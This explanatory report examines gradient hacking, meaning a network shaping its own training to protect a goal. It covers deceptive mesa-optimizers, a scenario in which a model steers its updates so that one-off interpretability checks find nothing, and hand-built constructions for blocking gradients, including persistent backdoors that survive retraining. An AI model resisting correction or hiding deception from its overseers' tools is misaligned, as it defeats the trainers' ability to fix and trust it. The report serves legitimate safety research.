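# Hand-built networks and meta-learning as evidence that a neural network can shape its own training

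## How training changes a network, and what it would mean for the network to shape that

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Engineers usually set the weights by training rather than by hand. They start with random values and run a procedure that changes the weights a little at a time until the network does well on a set of examples. This procedure is usually described as shaping the network without being influenced by it.

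Since 2019 some AI safety researchers have asked whether a network could also influence its own training, so that a network with a goal its trainers dislike could keep that goal through training that should remove it. Part of the evidence comes from networks whose weights people have either written by hand or found by meta-learning, in which an outer round of training searches for starting weights that make an inner round turn out a certain way. Some of these networks block updates, some redirect them, and in some one part controls how another part learns. Each proves that at least one network with its property exists, but doesn't by itself establish how common such networks are or whether ordinary training would ever produce one. How strongly they support the concern that a network could protect its goal depends on what a training step does to a network.

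### A gradient step on two weights

A neural network is made of units, or artificial neurons. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) explains them for readers with no background. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts both the weights and the biases, and the word "weights" usually refers to both. The method is old, but Donner and colleagues point out that current frontier models still contain all its core ideas.

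Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. A gradient step multiplies each slope by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from that weight. The rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the gradient and η is the learning rate.

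A network with two weights is enough to see the rule work. A hidden unit multiplies the input x by a, and an output unit multiplies the result by b, so the output is abx. Let x be 1, let the wanted output be 3, and start with a = 2 and b = 0.5. The network outputs 1. Taking half the squared error as the loss gives

L = ½(abx − 3)² = ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

The chain rule of calculus gives the slopes. The rate at which the loss changes with a equals the rate at which the loss changes with the output, times the rate at which the output changes with a. The first factor is the error, 1 − 3 = −2. The second is bx = 0.5, so the slope for a is −1. For b, the second factor is ax = 2, so the slope is −4. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rises to 2.1 and b to 0.9. The output becomes 1.89, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.62.

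Calculating from the slopes alone would have given a drop to 0.3. But the slopes are exact only at the starting point, and the loss curve flattens as the output approaches 3. Gradient descent is a local method because each step uses only the slopes at the current weights.

Bigger networks are trained the same way. Backpropagation computes the slopes by applying the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output (*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics*, 2026). Computing the loss over a whole dataset before every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small batch of the data. Because the batches differ, the steps are noisy. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), too large a learning rate can make SGD diverge and a very small one makes it slow, but a sufficiently small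 one brings it near a local minimum, a point where no small change in the weights lowers the loss. If the rate also shrinks slowly over time, SGD converges to a local minimum almost surely "under mild conditions" (*Machine Learning*, 2025), which matter later in this report.

### The influence every network has

In the worked example, the slope for a contained b, and the slope for b contained a. This follows from the chain rule and holds wherever one layer feeds another. As a result, the same training step can change two networks differently even if they compute the same function. The three networks in this table all compute the same function, since ab = 1 in each, and they receive the same example with the same learning rate of 0.1.

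| Starting a and b | Slopes for a and b | a and b after one step | New output | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0.5 | −1 and −4 | 2.1 and 0.9 | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| 1 and 1 | −2 and −2 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| 10 and 0.1 | −0.2 and −20 | 10.02 and 2.1 | 21.04 | 162.8 |

Before the training step, the three networks give identical outputs for every input. After it, two have improved by different amounts and the third has far overshot the target, because its weight of 10 multiplies every change in b by ten. With the learning rate lowered to 0.01, the third network does best, with an output of 3.0006 after one step. Changing a network's weights without changing its outputs is called reparameterization, and it can greatly alter how the network responds to training.

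In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) treat this mutual dependence as a general principle of layered networks, in which the size of one layer sets how fast the others change. They contrast this with a single-layer model, where each weight changes according only to its own distance from its target. For the layered network, they show that a² − b² stays constant throughout training in the limit of very small steps. Weights that start at 2 and 0.5 therefore end near 2.33 and 1.29, while weights that start at 1 and 1 both end at 1.73. Both networks output 3, the product set by the data, but their starting weights determine how that product is divided between a and b.

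The starting weights also affect how long learning takes. For a target of 1 and standardized inputs, the formulas of Nam and colleagues imply that a two-layer model gets halfway to the target in about 2.3 units of training time when both weights start at 0.1, and in about 4.6 when they start at 0.01. A single-layer model starting from zero takes 0.7. When one layer starts with a much larger weight than the other, its weight hardly changes and the other layer does nearly all the learning. These effects don't require ReLU or any other nonlinearity in the network's function. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) shows that even in purely linear networks, the weights follow coupled nonlinear equations under gradient descent.

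Every network influences its own training, much as a boulder's shape influences how it rolls downhill, but this settles nothing about safety. A more useful notion is self-shaping, in which a network's current weights determine how later gradient steps change it in a way that favours a particular outcome. The description of that outcome must do more than restate what happened. For instance, one might ask whether a certain behaviour survives retraining more often from these weights than from others that give the same outputs. Gradient hacking is the narrower case in which the network brings about self-shaping through its own computation, in service of a goal it has. The term therefore applies only if something in the network deserves to be called a goal.

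### Goals inside a network, and the idea of gradient hacking

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the standard vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in without running a search, though the person who designed it was one. SGD is an optimizer because it searches over weights for a low loss. It is called the base optimizer, and the loss is the base objective. If the network that SGD finds runs a search of its own, for example over plans of action, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard by which it picks plans is its mesa-objective.

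Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole network that runs the search, not a smaller agent inside it. They also distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-learning, where somebody sets out to produce a good learning procedure, because a mesa-optimizer arises when search helps with some other task.

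The worrying case, in their account, is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the base objective well enough to score highly on it, but seeks that score only as a means to its own mesa-objective. Such a system would have a reason to prevent gradient steps from rewriting its mesa-objective. A footnote in the paper raised this possibility. Hubinger (2019) named it and briefly explained in *Gradient hacking* that a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer might purposefully act to make gradient descent update it in a particular way.

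Hubinger's main example has the model check whether its objective still meets some criterion and fail badly if it does not. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss for each weight with the other weights held fixed. For a weight that encodes the objective, the slope would include the increase in loss from the failure that changing the weight would cause, so the update would leave the objective alone. If the model ever did fail for this reason, training would probably delete the check, so the trick, as Hubinger puts it, is "never to actually get there". He also argued that a model only has to create a ridge in the loss to steer the gradient, and can leave the minima where they are.

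A second scenario in the same post requires the model to do more than preserve itself. The trainers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, but the tools are expensive, so they plan to run them only once, at the end. A model that knew this could steer its updates until its deceptive behaviour was hard-coded and the deceptive reasoning was gone, so the tools would find nothing.

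In a review of Hubinger's post, Adam Shimi asked what would stop the same gradient step from slightly weakening the check that protects the objective. He thought lasting protection would need some self-correcting mechanism, which made it seem less likely to him. Larsen and Kwa later challenged readers to build a network with such protection. Another reviewer thought the post's definition was too narrow, because part of a network might exploit the way SGD works without containing any search, much as a cancer exploits the body's growth without planning to.

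Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, offered a looser definition with two conditions. The model must know something about possible courses of training that the training algorithm does not use when computing updates, such as facts about distant parts of the loss landscape. It must also use that knowledge to influence its training over the medium term, "even if the effects wash out in the long term". The definition requires neither deception nor permanent effects. Ngo includes temporary effects because they might last until the model goes into use, or until it is clever enough to misbehave in other ways.

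The looser standard includes cases that Hubinger's check would not cover. At a saddle point, where the loss decreases in more than one direction, a small push could decide which way training goes, and a model might choose outputs that provide that push. Ngo doubts that Hubinger's mechanism works as described. He does not dispute that a model might steer itself to some extent, and says the disagreement is about whether it can create new local minima.

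He also acknowledges that the category may not be a natural one. Under his definition, a model that could earn a high reward by seizing a datacentre, but never tries because it has learned to obey people, counts as a gradient hacker, though it seems to be simply acting on a learned goal. He later renamed his umbrella category "credit hacking" and kept "gradient hacking" for the part that exploits gradient descent itself. The literature therefore uses "gradient hacking" in several senses, and readers who see a claim that it is possible or impossible have to check which one the writer meant.

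### The landscape stays fixed

*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (Gao, 2021) argues that in ordinary training a network cannot reshape the terrain SGD moves over, although talk of ridges suggests that it can. The height of this terrain is the loss on all the training data, and there is one direction for each weight. For the two-weight network, the terrain lies over a plane with coordinates a and b, and the height at each point is ½(ab − 3)². The three starting points in the table are points on that plane, all at height 2. A gradient step moves the network from one point to another, but no choice of weights changes the height anywhere. Any ridge was there before training began, and the most a network can do is have weights that place it next to the ridge.

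Gao does not conclude that gradient hacking is impossible. He compares the situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already either filled a closed box or left it empty, based on what it expects a person to choose. The person's choice cannot change the contents, but the contents depend on what kind of chooser the person is. Ngo uses the same idea to defend the older way of talking. The loss at each point in the landscape depends on how the model with those weights thinks, so the model can be described as "choosing" its landscape even though the landscape never changes. The two descriptions are compatible, but Gao's is harder to misuse because it requires anyone proposing a form of gradient hacking to say where in the landscape the network starts and where gradient steps take it.

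The intuition that some weights shape the terrain for others has some basis. Gao uses the term "partial landscape" for the loss as a function of some weights while the rest stay fixed. In the two-weight network, the value of a affects how b learns. With a held at 2, the loss is lowest at b = 1.5, and with a held at 1, it is lowest at b = 3. With a held at 0, the loss is 4.5 whatever b is, so the slope for b is zero and b cannot learn.

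But a is a weight too, so SGD also changes it. Suppose a = 0 and b = 1. The slope for a is then −3, and one step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes a to 0.3. This gives b a slope again at the next step, so b was protected for only one step. Gao encountered the general form of this problem when he tried to design a network in which one group of weights held steady while it shaped the partial landscape of the rest towards a chosen goal. Gradient descent moved the controlling weights along with everything else, and he came to regard the difficulty as fundamental to unforced designs.

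He proposes defining gradient hackers, relative to a given mesa-objective, as regions of the map from which training tends to improve the network by the standard of that mesa-objective. He admits that he had not managed to make this definition precise, but he uses it to distinguish three cases and argues that any gradient hacker must fall into one of them.

A convergent gradient hacker settles at a local minimum of the base objective that also serves the mesa-objective. Gao imagines a loss with two minima. At the first, the model always behaves perfectly and the loss is 0.0. At the second, it behaves perfectly 99 per cent of the time and does something extremely dangerous the rest of the time, and the loss is 0.1. SGD could settle at the second. Even a perfect loss guarantees little about inputs that never occur in training. A network that reads handwritten digits flawlessly would have the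 same loss if it also contained a dormant harmful routine, triggered only by the solution to a famous unsolved factoring problem. Gao guesses that "nothing too crazy happens in practice", since bad local minima seem to become rarer as the number of weights grows, but he says he has no rigorous argument for this.

A nonconvergent gradient hacker never reaches a minimum, because it exploits some failing in the optimizer. Such failings would occur where the mild conditions assumed by the convergence theorems don't hold. Gao mentions rounding errors, which can make the computed gradient differ from the true one, and loss functions too jagged for the proofs to apply. One of the proofs he cites excludes ReLU networks altogether. Training can also get stuck at a saddle point. When both weights in the two-weight network are exactly zero, both slopes are zero, so the weights never change and the loss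 stays at 4.5, though almost any nudge would set them moving again. Developers also stop training large models well before convergence to save computing power, so a region that SGD crosses slowly enough could matter as much as one it never leaves.

A nonstationary gradient hacker changes the loss itself, which is possible when the model's behaviour affects its training data. This is always the case in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. In Ngo's example, which is the simplest, a model knows an action would earn a high reward but never takes it, so the action isn't reinforced until random exploration tries it. Gao's example is a model whose jokes people repost online, where a later scrape collects them as training data for the model. Supervised training on a fixed dataset doesn't allow this feedback, so evidence from reinforcement learning does little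 to settle whether a network could steer itself under plain SGD.

### Six questions for any example

Gao's cases sort mechanisms by how they get past the optimizer. To judge a demonstration, we also need to ask other questions, and a construction can do well on one of them and badly on another.

The most basic question is whether weights with the claimed property exist at all. A single network, however odd, is enough to show that they do, provided the property is defined precisely. For example, "resists training" might mean that certain slopes are exactly zero, that they are merely small, or that a behaviour outlasts a given amount of retraining. A network can have one of these properties and lack the others.

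It also matters whether the protected part does useful work. If the loss does not depend on a part of the network at all, the slopes for that part are zero and SGD leaves it alone, so this kind of protection is easy to achieve. But the goal in Hubinger's story directs the model's behaviour throughout training, and a part that affects the outputs will generally receive some gradient through the chain rule. A demonstration on an unused part is therefore much weaker evidence about goals than one on a part the network relies on.

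Selectivity concerns what else the network can still learn. A network that no gradient step can change keeps all its behaviours, but its loss also stops falling, and its trainers would notice and start again. Hubinger's model has to keep its objective fixed while the rest of it improves. The model in the one-off inspection scenario has to be even more selective, because it must guide its updates towards a specific replacement for its own reasoning.

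An effect is durable if it survives a change of conditions, such as another optimizer, other data or a longer run. A trick that depends on rounding may stop working when an engineer switches number formats. A saddle point that holds a network in place under the exact gradient may not hold it against the noise of small batches. How much durability is enough depends on the threat, and the definitions differ on this. Ngo would count an effect that fades after deployment, while a convergent gradient hacker in Gao's sense has to stay in place however long training continues.

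Reachability is the question of whether ordinary training, from a standard random start, would arrive at such weights. In a review, Shimi complained that Hubinger's post mostly explained how a model could hack its gradient and left open how training could create such a model. Gao suspects that very few starting points lead to a network that combines a perfect loss with a malicious part, because the gradient doesn't help build a part that does not lower the loss. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that SGD need not find the specific machinery, because it might find a general problem-solver that then works out the strategy for itself. The commenter compared this to evolution, which gave people the ability to reason about Newcomb's problem without ever selecting for a particular answer to it. Shimi granted that this might be right, but thought cases that need less intelligence would be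 easier to study. How close a hand-built circuit is to the networks that SGD normally finds is evidence about whether SGD could find the machinery directly, but hardly any evidence about whether it could find a problem-solver that works out the strategy.

The last question, authorship, is whether the model's own computation brings about the effect or somebody else did the reasoning and wrote the result into the weights. Hubinger's definition includes the word "purposefully", and Ngo's requires the model to use knowledge it holds. LessWrong's *Gradient Hacking* page, which indexes that forum's posts on the subject, uses "intentionally". Shimi explained that the distinction matters because catching a model hacking its gradient is evidence about what it may do next. A model that merely happens to have the same gradient would look the same during training, so one has to look inside the model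 to tell the two cases apart.

The term "gradient hacking" has still come to be used more loosely. Starlight (2026), in *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, describes a hypothesis from Janus, a commentator on language models, about a model made by the AI company Anthropic. The model often declared its good motives in its answers, and according to the hypothesis, reinforcement learning strengthened those motives along with the answers. Starlight asks whether this counts as gradient hacking, and concludes that under normal training conditions the model was probably not doing it on purpose. She thinks Anthropic wasn't either. If the hypothesis is right, the model's outputs gave its training a definite direction without anyone planning it, and the answers to the first five questions would be the same as if it had been deliberate.

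## Hand-built networks that receive no gradient

A weight whose gradient is exactly zero does not change at any learning rate, so the simplest way to make a network resist training is to choose weights with zero gradients. Several researchers have written down such weights, and some of their examples fit on one line. Getting zero gradients in a part of the network that does useful work is much harder.

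### Saturated units

A unit is saturated when its input lies where its output is flat. ReLU is flat for all negative inputs, so a strongly negative bias is enough to saturate it. Take the network

f(x) = b + v·ReLU(wx + c)

with w = 1, c = −3, v = 2 and b = 1, and let the inputs x range from −1 to 1. ReLU then receives x − 3, which lies between −4 and −2, so it outputs zero and the network outputs 1 for every x.

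Suppose the trainers want the output to equal x. The network can do this exactly with w = 1, c = 1, v = 1 and b = −1, which give ReLU(x + 1) − 1 = x throughout the range. But gradient steps never reach these values. The gradient for each weight is the error times the rate at which the output changes with that weight. This rate is zero for v because ReLU's output is zero, and zero for w and c because ReLU's slope is zero. Only b has a nonzero rate, of 1. With inputs spread evenly over the range, the error averages 1 at the start, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes b to 0.9. Later steps bring b towards 0, the mean of the target outputs. The loss (half the squared error) falls from 0.67 to 0.17 and stays there.

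The same thing happens in larger networks. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proved that if random starting weights leave a ReLU network with a constant output on all its training inputs, gradient-based training can only turn it into another constant. Under squared error that constant is the mean of the target outputs, and under absolute error it is the median. The result holds for SGD and for adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

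Weight decay doesn't revive the unit if it shrinks w and c at the same rate, even though it moves weights that have no gradient. It shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction at every step. Once w and c have both shrunk to a fraction s of their starting values, ReLU receives s(x − 3), which is still negative for every x in the range. Decay would revive the unit only if it acted mainly on c. With w still at 1, c would have to shrink to less than a third of its size before any input in the range could activate the unit. Some trainers exempt biases from decay, which makes the unit harder to revive because w shrinks while c stays at −3.

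New data can revive the unit. An input of 4 gives ReLU a value of 1 and makes all the slopes nonzero again. In a deep network, the layers below can also revive a unit by changing its inputs. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) uses a toy model to show a unit going inactive and recovering, and concludes that ReLU units often die during training but rarely stay dead throughout. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) describes cases in which dead units appear early and persist. Both can happen, and Shin and Karniadakis (2019) distinguish tentative from permanent death in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*. If every unit in a layer dies, no gradient gets past that layer, and *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) counts the whole network as dead.

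A network can saturate without anyone designing it to. Lu and colleagues trained networks with ten layers of two units each to output |x|, the absolute value of x. Two ReLU units in a single hidden layer can represent |x| exactly, yet more than 90 per cent of 1,000 runs collapsed to a constant. The problem is rare in wider networks. They estimate that a ten-layer network with ten units per layer starts out dead less than 1 per cent of the time. Ordinary training can therefore produce saturation, but in this form trainers see it as a failed run.

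Gao suggested a sturdier version for networks with batch normalization, which rescales a unit's values across each batch to have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies them by a trainable weight γ and adds another, β. Gao proposed γ = 0.00001 and β = −0.01, so that ReLU receives a positive number only if the rescaled value exceeds 1,000. No rescaled value can exceed √(n − 1) in a batch of n examples, which is about 32 for a batch of 1,024, so no training data could activate the unit. Both weights are tiny, so a penalty on large weights hardly affects them, and if decay shrinks them by the same proportion, the threshold stays at 1,000.

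He made the suggestion in a comment on *Meta learning to gradient hack* (Pope, 2021), which reports using meta-learning to find weights that resist retraining. Pope then checked his network and found that its last ReLUs were saturated too.

Gao was unimpressed by the trick because a ReLU blocks gradients to the weights behind it only when it passes no information forward. It can therefore protect only parts that the network doesn't use during training. Those parts may still affect the output later. In the worked example, an input of 4 produces an output of 3, although the unit had no effect on any training input.

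A unit with two flat regions can do slightly better, because it can pass on one bit of information while almost no gradient gets back through it. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If its input is always either −20 or 20, its output shows which of the two it received, and its slope is about 0.000000002. Gao objected that hardly anyone builds networks from sigmoid-like units any more, and that a network couldn't simply learn one, because the gradient could then change it.

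### The all-zero network

In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa (2023) asked readers to construct a network that returns to a chosen set of weights from every nearby starting point, although better weights exist elsewhere, or to prove that no such network exists. The network also had to compute its own gradient internally. James Payor replied with what he called a "troll example", a fully connected network with every weight and bias set to zero and no skip connections (links that let a signal bypass a layer).

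This blocks training for the same reason the two-weight network from the previous section got stuck with both weights at zero. In a deeper network, a zero layer blocks the gradient to the layers below it and sends nothing to the layers above. If there is an output bias, it moves to the mean of the target outputs, as b did in the saturated example, and no other weight changes.

The drawback is that the network computes nothing. Payor also pointed out that regular training would not reach these weights, since engineers initialize weights away from zero to avoid this problem. He offered the example as a basic ingredient for controlling where gradients go. He thought a real gradient hacker would have to use something like saturated ReLUs or altered attention weights, guided by a model of its inputs.

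Larsen replied that on most datasets the network fails the condition about nearby starting points, because its weights don't return to zero after a disturbance. In the two-weight case, suppose both weights start at 0.01, with a target output of 3 for an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Each early step multiplies both weights by about 1.3, and after 25 steps the output is 2.97. The weights return to zero only if the disturbance makes them exact opposites, such as 0.01 and −0.01.

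Deeper networks escape more slowly. With three weights in a row, the slope for each contains the product of the other two, which is tiny near zero. If all three start at 0.01, they take more than 300 steps to reach 1, compared with about 19 for the pair. Starting from 0.001 instead adds about nine steps for the pair but makes the three weights take ten times as long.

The difference arises because the loss at zero curves downwards in some direction for the pair but is flat to second order for the trio. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) cites a proof by Kawaguchi that saddles with no downward curvature exist in linear networks with several hidden layers but not in those with one. Nonlinear networks have similar saddles at zero, and *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calculates how long training takes to leave them when the activation functions are smooth.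 *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) found that the saddle at zero dominates the early training of deep ReLU networks that start with small weights. A long plateau could matter under Ngo's definition, which counts temporary effects, but the network isn't doing anything during it.

Larsen's objection also assumes that the trainers don't use weight decay. In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) proved that with weight decay and at least two hidden layers, the all-zero point of a linear network is always a local minimum. With one hidden layer, it is either a saddle or the global minimum. The three-weight network behaves as they predict. If decay adds 0.03 times each weight to that weight's slope, three weights of 0.009 shrink to zero, while three weights of 0.011 grow away from it.

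Weight decay, an ordinary part of training, can therefore make the all-zero network stable, so that training brings nearby weights back to zero. According to Ziyin and colleagues, even common starting weights can be close enough for this to happen if the relation between inputs and wanted outputs is weak. Their proof covers linear networks with a single output. They also trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with increasing amounts of weight decay, and its performance eventually dropped to that of a model that had learned nothing. Such a minimum resembles Gao's convergent gradient hacker in that training settles there while better weights exist, but the all-zero network contains nothing that could be a goal.

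### Staircases and stop-gradients

A more useful flat function would let information through. Gao discusses several candidates in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, which summarizes a group of researchers' attempt to build a complete example by hand. In their design, an honest subnetwork performs the trainers' task, a malicious subnetwork has its own task, and an enforcement mechanism spoils the honest output whenever the malicious subnetwork does badly. Training should then improve the malicious subnetwork, because that prevents the spoiling. For example, if the model classifies scientific papers, one function could extract the body of each paper and another its abstract, and the malicious subnetwork would learn to write summaries.

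For this to work, the two functions that define the malicious task have to stay fixed. Otherwise gradient descent would make the task easier until it became trivial. The enforcement mechanism also has to stay fixed, or training would disable it. The group found neither a working example nor a proof that none exists.

A staircase function would protect the functions that define the task from gradient updates, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps. Rounding down to one decimal place, for example, is a staircase that preserves a number to within 0.1. A staircase with 1,024 steps can pass ten bits, while a saturated sigmoid passes one. But Gao doubted that a network could easily learn a staircase or keep it stable.

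A step function built from two ReLUs can block the gradient at first but let it through after one update. The function ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 for negative z, rises to 1 at z = 1, and is flat after that. At z = 2, the two ReLUs output 2 and 1. Their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the total is 1 and the slopes with respect to z cancel. The weights that compute z therefore receive no gradient, but the outgoing weights do. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to the total is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update changes the outgoing weights to 0.8 and −1.1. The total drops to 0.5, and its slope with respect to z becomes −0.3, so the gradient reaches the weights that compute z at the next update.

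Building the flat function into the architecture avoids this, because an architecture has no weights for the gradient to change. Machine-learning software also includes a stop-gradient operation, which passes a number forward unchanged and treats its slope as zero in the backward pass. Gao points to a similar break in language models trained by reinforcement learning, which turn their output into discrete words and then read them back. No gradient passes through the choice of a word. Developers also block gradients on purpose. *Gradient Routing* runs backpropagation as usual but sets chosen gradients to zero on chosen data, for instance to confine what a model knows about trees to a few known places. All of these devices work, but people designed them into the system, and a network can use them only where they already exist.

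Stop-gradients would also block too much in Gao's design, because gradients have to pass through the enforcement mechanism to reach the malicious subnetwork, even though the mechanism itself must not change. Gao thought the best hope was a fixed structure that happened to do the mechanism's job. He noted that an attention layer, which compares two sets of numbers and uses the result to weight a third, would come close if it first scaled the two sets to unit length. It would compare the malicious subnetwork's prediction with its target and use the result to weight the honest output. He admitted that this could not be relied on across architectures.

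The group also considered less direct methods. If the honest subnetwork used the protected functions, training might preserve them. This would work only if the functions were already close to optimal for the honest task, since otherwise training would change them to suit it. Multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero would protect it completely, but the subnetwork would then have no influence on the rest of the model during training. The multiplier would also have to be fixed, because a trainable multiplier set to zero receives its own gradient, as the weight *a* did in the two-weight network.

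Gao also raised, as a question for further work, whether a network could exploit the limited precision of computer arithmetic. When training uses low-precision numbers, the software often multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and lowers the factor if any gradient becomes too large to store. Part of the network might therefore produce such large gradients that the software lowers the factor until gradients elsewhere round to zero. Whether this would work depends on the number format and scaling rule that engineers choose.

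### Two identical copies

A commenter on Gao's post proposed redundancy. If two separate pieces of logic can each produce the output that serves a mesa-optimizer's objective, changing a single weight in either piece makes no difference, because the other piece still produces that output. The gradient for each weight should therefore be close to zero.

Gao had in mind a version with two identical subnetworks and a check that ruins the output if they disagree. In *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*, he explains that this works well against an optimizer that makes random changes and keeps the good ones. A random change is very unlikely to alter both copies in the same way, whereas gradient descent changes both at once.

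For example, suppose the copies output f₁ and f₂, both equal to 1, the network outputs their average, and the target is 3. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of 100(f₁ − f₂)² for disagreement, so it starts at 2. A random change that raises f₁ alone to 1.1 increases the loss to 2.90, so a random search rejects it. But the penalty has zero slope where the copies agree, and the slope from the error is −1 for each copy. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.001 therefore raises both outputs to 1.001, and the penalty stays at zero.

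No cleverer smooth check would help. Gao proved this with the chain rule. Let y = C(f₁, f₂) be any smooth function that combines the two outputs. To block the gradient to both copies whenever they agree, it must satisfy

∂C/∂f₁ = ∂C/∂f₂ = 0 wherever f₁ = f₂.

Now let g(x) = C(x, x), the combined output when both copies output x. By the chain rule,

dg/dx = ∂C/∂f₁ + ∂C/∂f₂ = 0 for every x,

so g is constant. As long as the copies agree, the rest of the network gets the same number whatever they compute. They are protected only because they have no influence.

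The proof assumes that the gradient vanishes at every value on which the copies might agree, but the commenter's proposal can work under a weaker condition. Let p and q be the strengths of two signals, and combine them as y = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals 1 if either signal is 1. When both are 1, the slopes of y with respect to p and q are both zero, although the function is smooth and not constant. When p = q, the slope of y is 2(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 1. So redundancy can hold one particular output in place, but it can't protect copies whose output varies continuously with the input, as most useful computations require. Gao conceded part of this when he wrote that the problem arises if the scheme is meant to stabilize different possible functions.

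He also had to say how smooth C must be. ReLU networks have corners, so he allowed C's slope to be undefined at a countable set of points. He did not think continuity alone was enough, and cited the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Beren Millidge later argued more generally that working parts of smooth networks are hard to protect.

### Three copies and a vote

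A theorem in cryptography seems to contradict this. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a client who buys a trained network from a dishonest supplier would undo the supplier's tampering by training it further. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero at the network's weights. They prove that for any network N of depth d, there is a network N′ of depth d + 1 that gives the same output for every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ is larger than N by at most a constant factor, and building it takes time proportional to the size of N.

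The construction puts three copies of N side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the new unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter at most one vote, so the majority stays the same. The result also stays the same if the voting unit's threshold moves anywhere between 0 and 3, or if any one of its three coefficients changes from 1 to any number above −½. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero, and by the chain rule so is the derivative of any loss computed from the output.

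Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for neural networks without specifying the kind of unit, but their proof depends on thresholded outputs. They formally define a network as layers of perceptrons, units that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, though they say they use the term loosely to include other kinds of unit. The step about the voting unit requires the three copies to output all zeros or all ones, which an ordinary network with a continuous output doesn't do.

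Networks of perceptrons hardly need the extra copies. A perceptron's output is flat on both sides of its threshold, so its weights already have zero slopes unless the input is exactly at the threshold. To train such networks, engineers usually substitute an artificial slope in the backward pass, which would also remove this protection. The copies deal with inputs exactly at a threshold, and they let a weight change more without affecting the output. Goldwasser and colleagues put the limit at 1.5 for any single weight. This holds for only one weight at a time, because the same change in all three copies affects N′ exactly as it would affect N.

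With continuous outputs, the natural substitute for a majority vote is the median of the three values. Suppose all three copies output 1 and the target is 3. Changing one copy leaves the median at 1, so the slope with respect to each copy is zero. But raising all three together raises the median by the same amount. The separate slopes don't capture this because the median has a corner where the copies agree.

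In practice, software passes the gradient to whichever copy supplied the median. If each copy's output is a single trainable number and the learning rate is 0.1, the first step raises one copy to 1.2, but the median is still 1. The next step raises another copy to 1.2, which brings the median to 1.2. Two more steps bring the median to 1.38. The network learns at about half the usual speed, and the third copy stays at 1.

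The two results are therefore compatible. Gao's proof is about smooth combinations of outputs that can take any value in a range. The copies in the theorem take only two values, and the vote is flat around both. The vote jumps only between them, at sums that never occur while the copies agree. Gao had already excluded functions this abrupt, remarking that anyone who allows them might as well use a staircase function without redundancy. A thresholded output carries one bit while staying where the function is flat, as a sigmoid does with inputs of −20 and 20.

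As an existence proof, the theorem is stronger than the saturated unit or the all-zero network, because the protected weights perform all of the network's computation. The network even behaves the same under weight decay if the decay shrinks each perceptron's weights and threshold by the same fraction, because each sum stays on the same side of its threshold. But the protection isn't selective, so it also stops the client's loss from improving.

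Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a case that affects only part of the network. If a hidden part ends in a ReLU or threshold unit that stays off for every input the client can produce, the weights behind that unit get no gradient from the client's training, while the rest of the network can still learn. This would be enough for a supplier who can switch the part on later, but a part that is always off can't contain a goal that directs the model's behaviour throughout training.

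## Why a working part of a smooth network is hard to protect

Several researchers have tried, mostly in informal online discussions, to design a network that protects a working goal from training, but none produced a complete example. Most of the attempts fail because the protecting machinery also consists of weights, which training changes along with the rest.

### A check that punishes change

Hubinger originally suggested that a model could check its own objective and fail badly if the objective had changed. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* explains why this can't stop a gradient step. Where a loss is smooth, its slope at a point is the same from either side, so if a tiny increase in a weight raises the loss, a tiny decrease lowers it. A severe failure that begins some distance away doesn't affect the slope at the current point, and gradient descent moves the weight unless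 that slope is zero. In *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, Ngo also objected to Hubinger's example, and Hubinger said by email in November 2022 that he no longer endorsed it.

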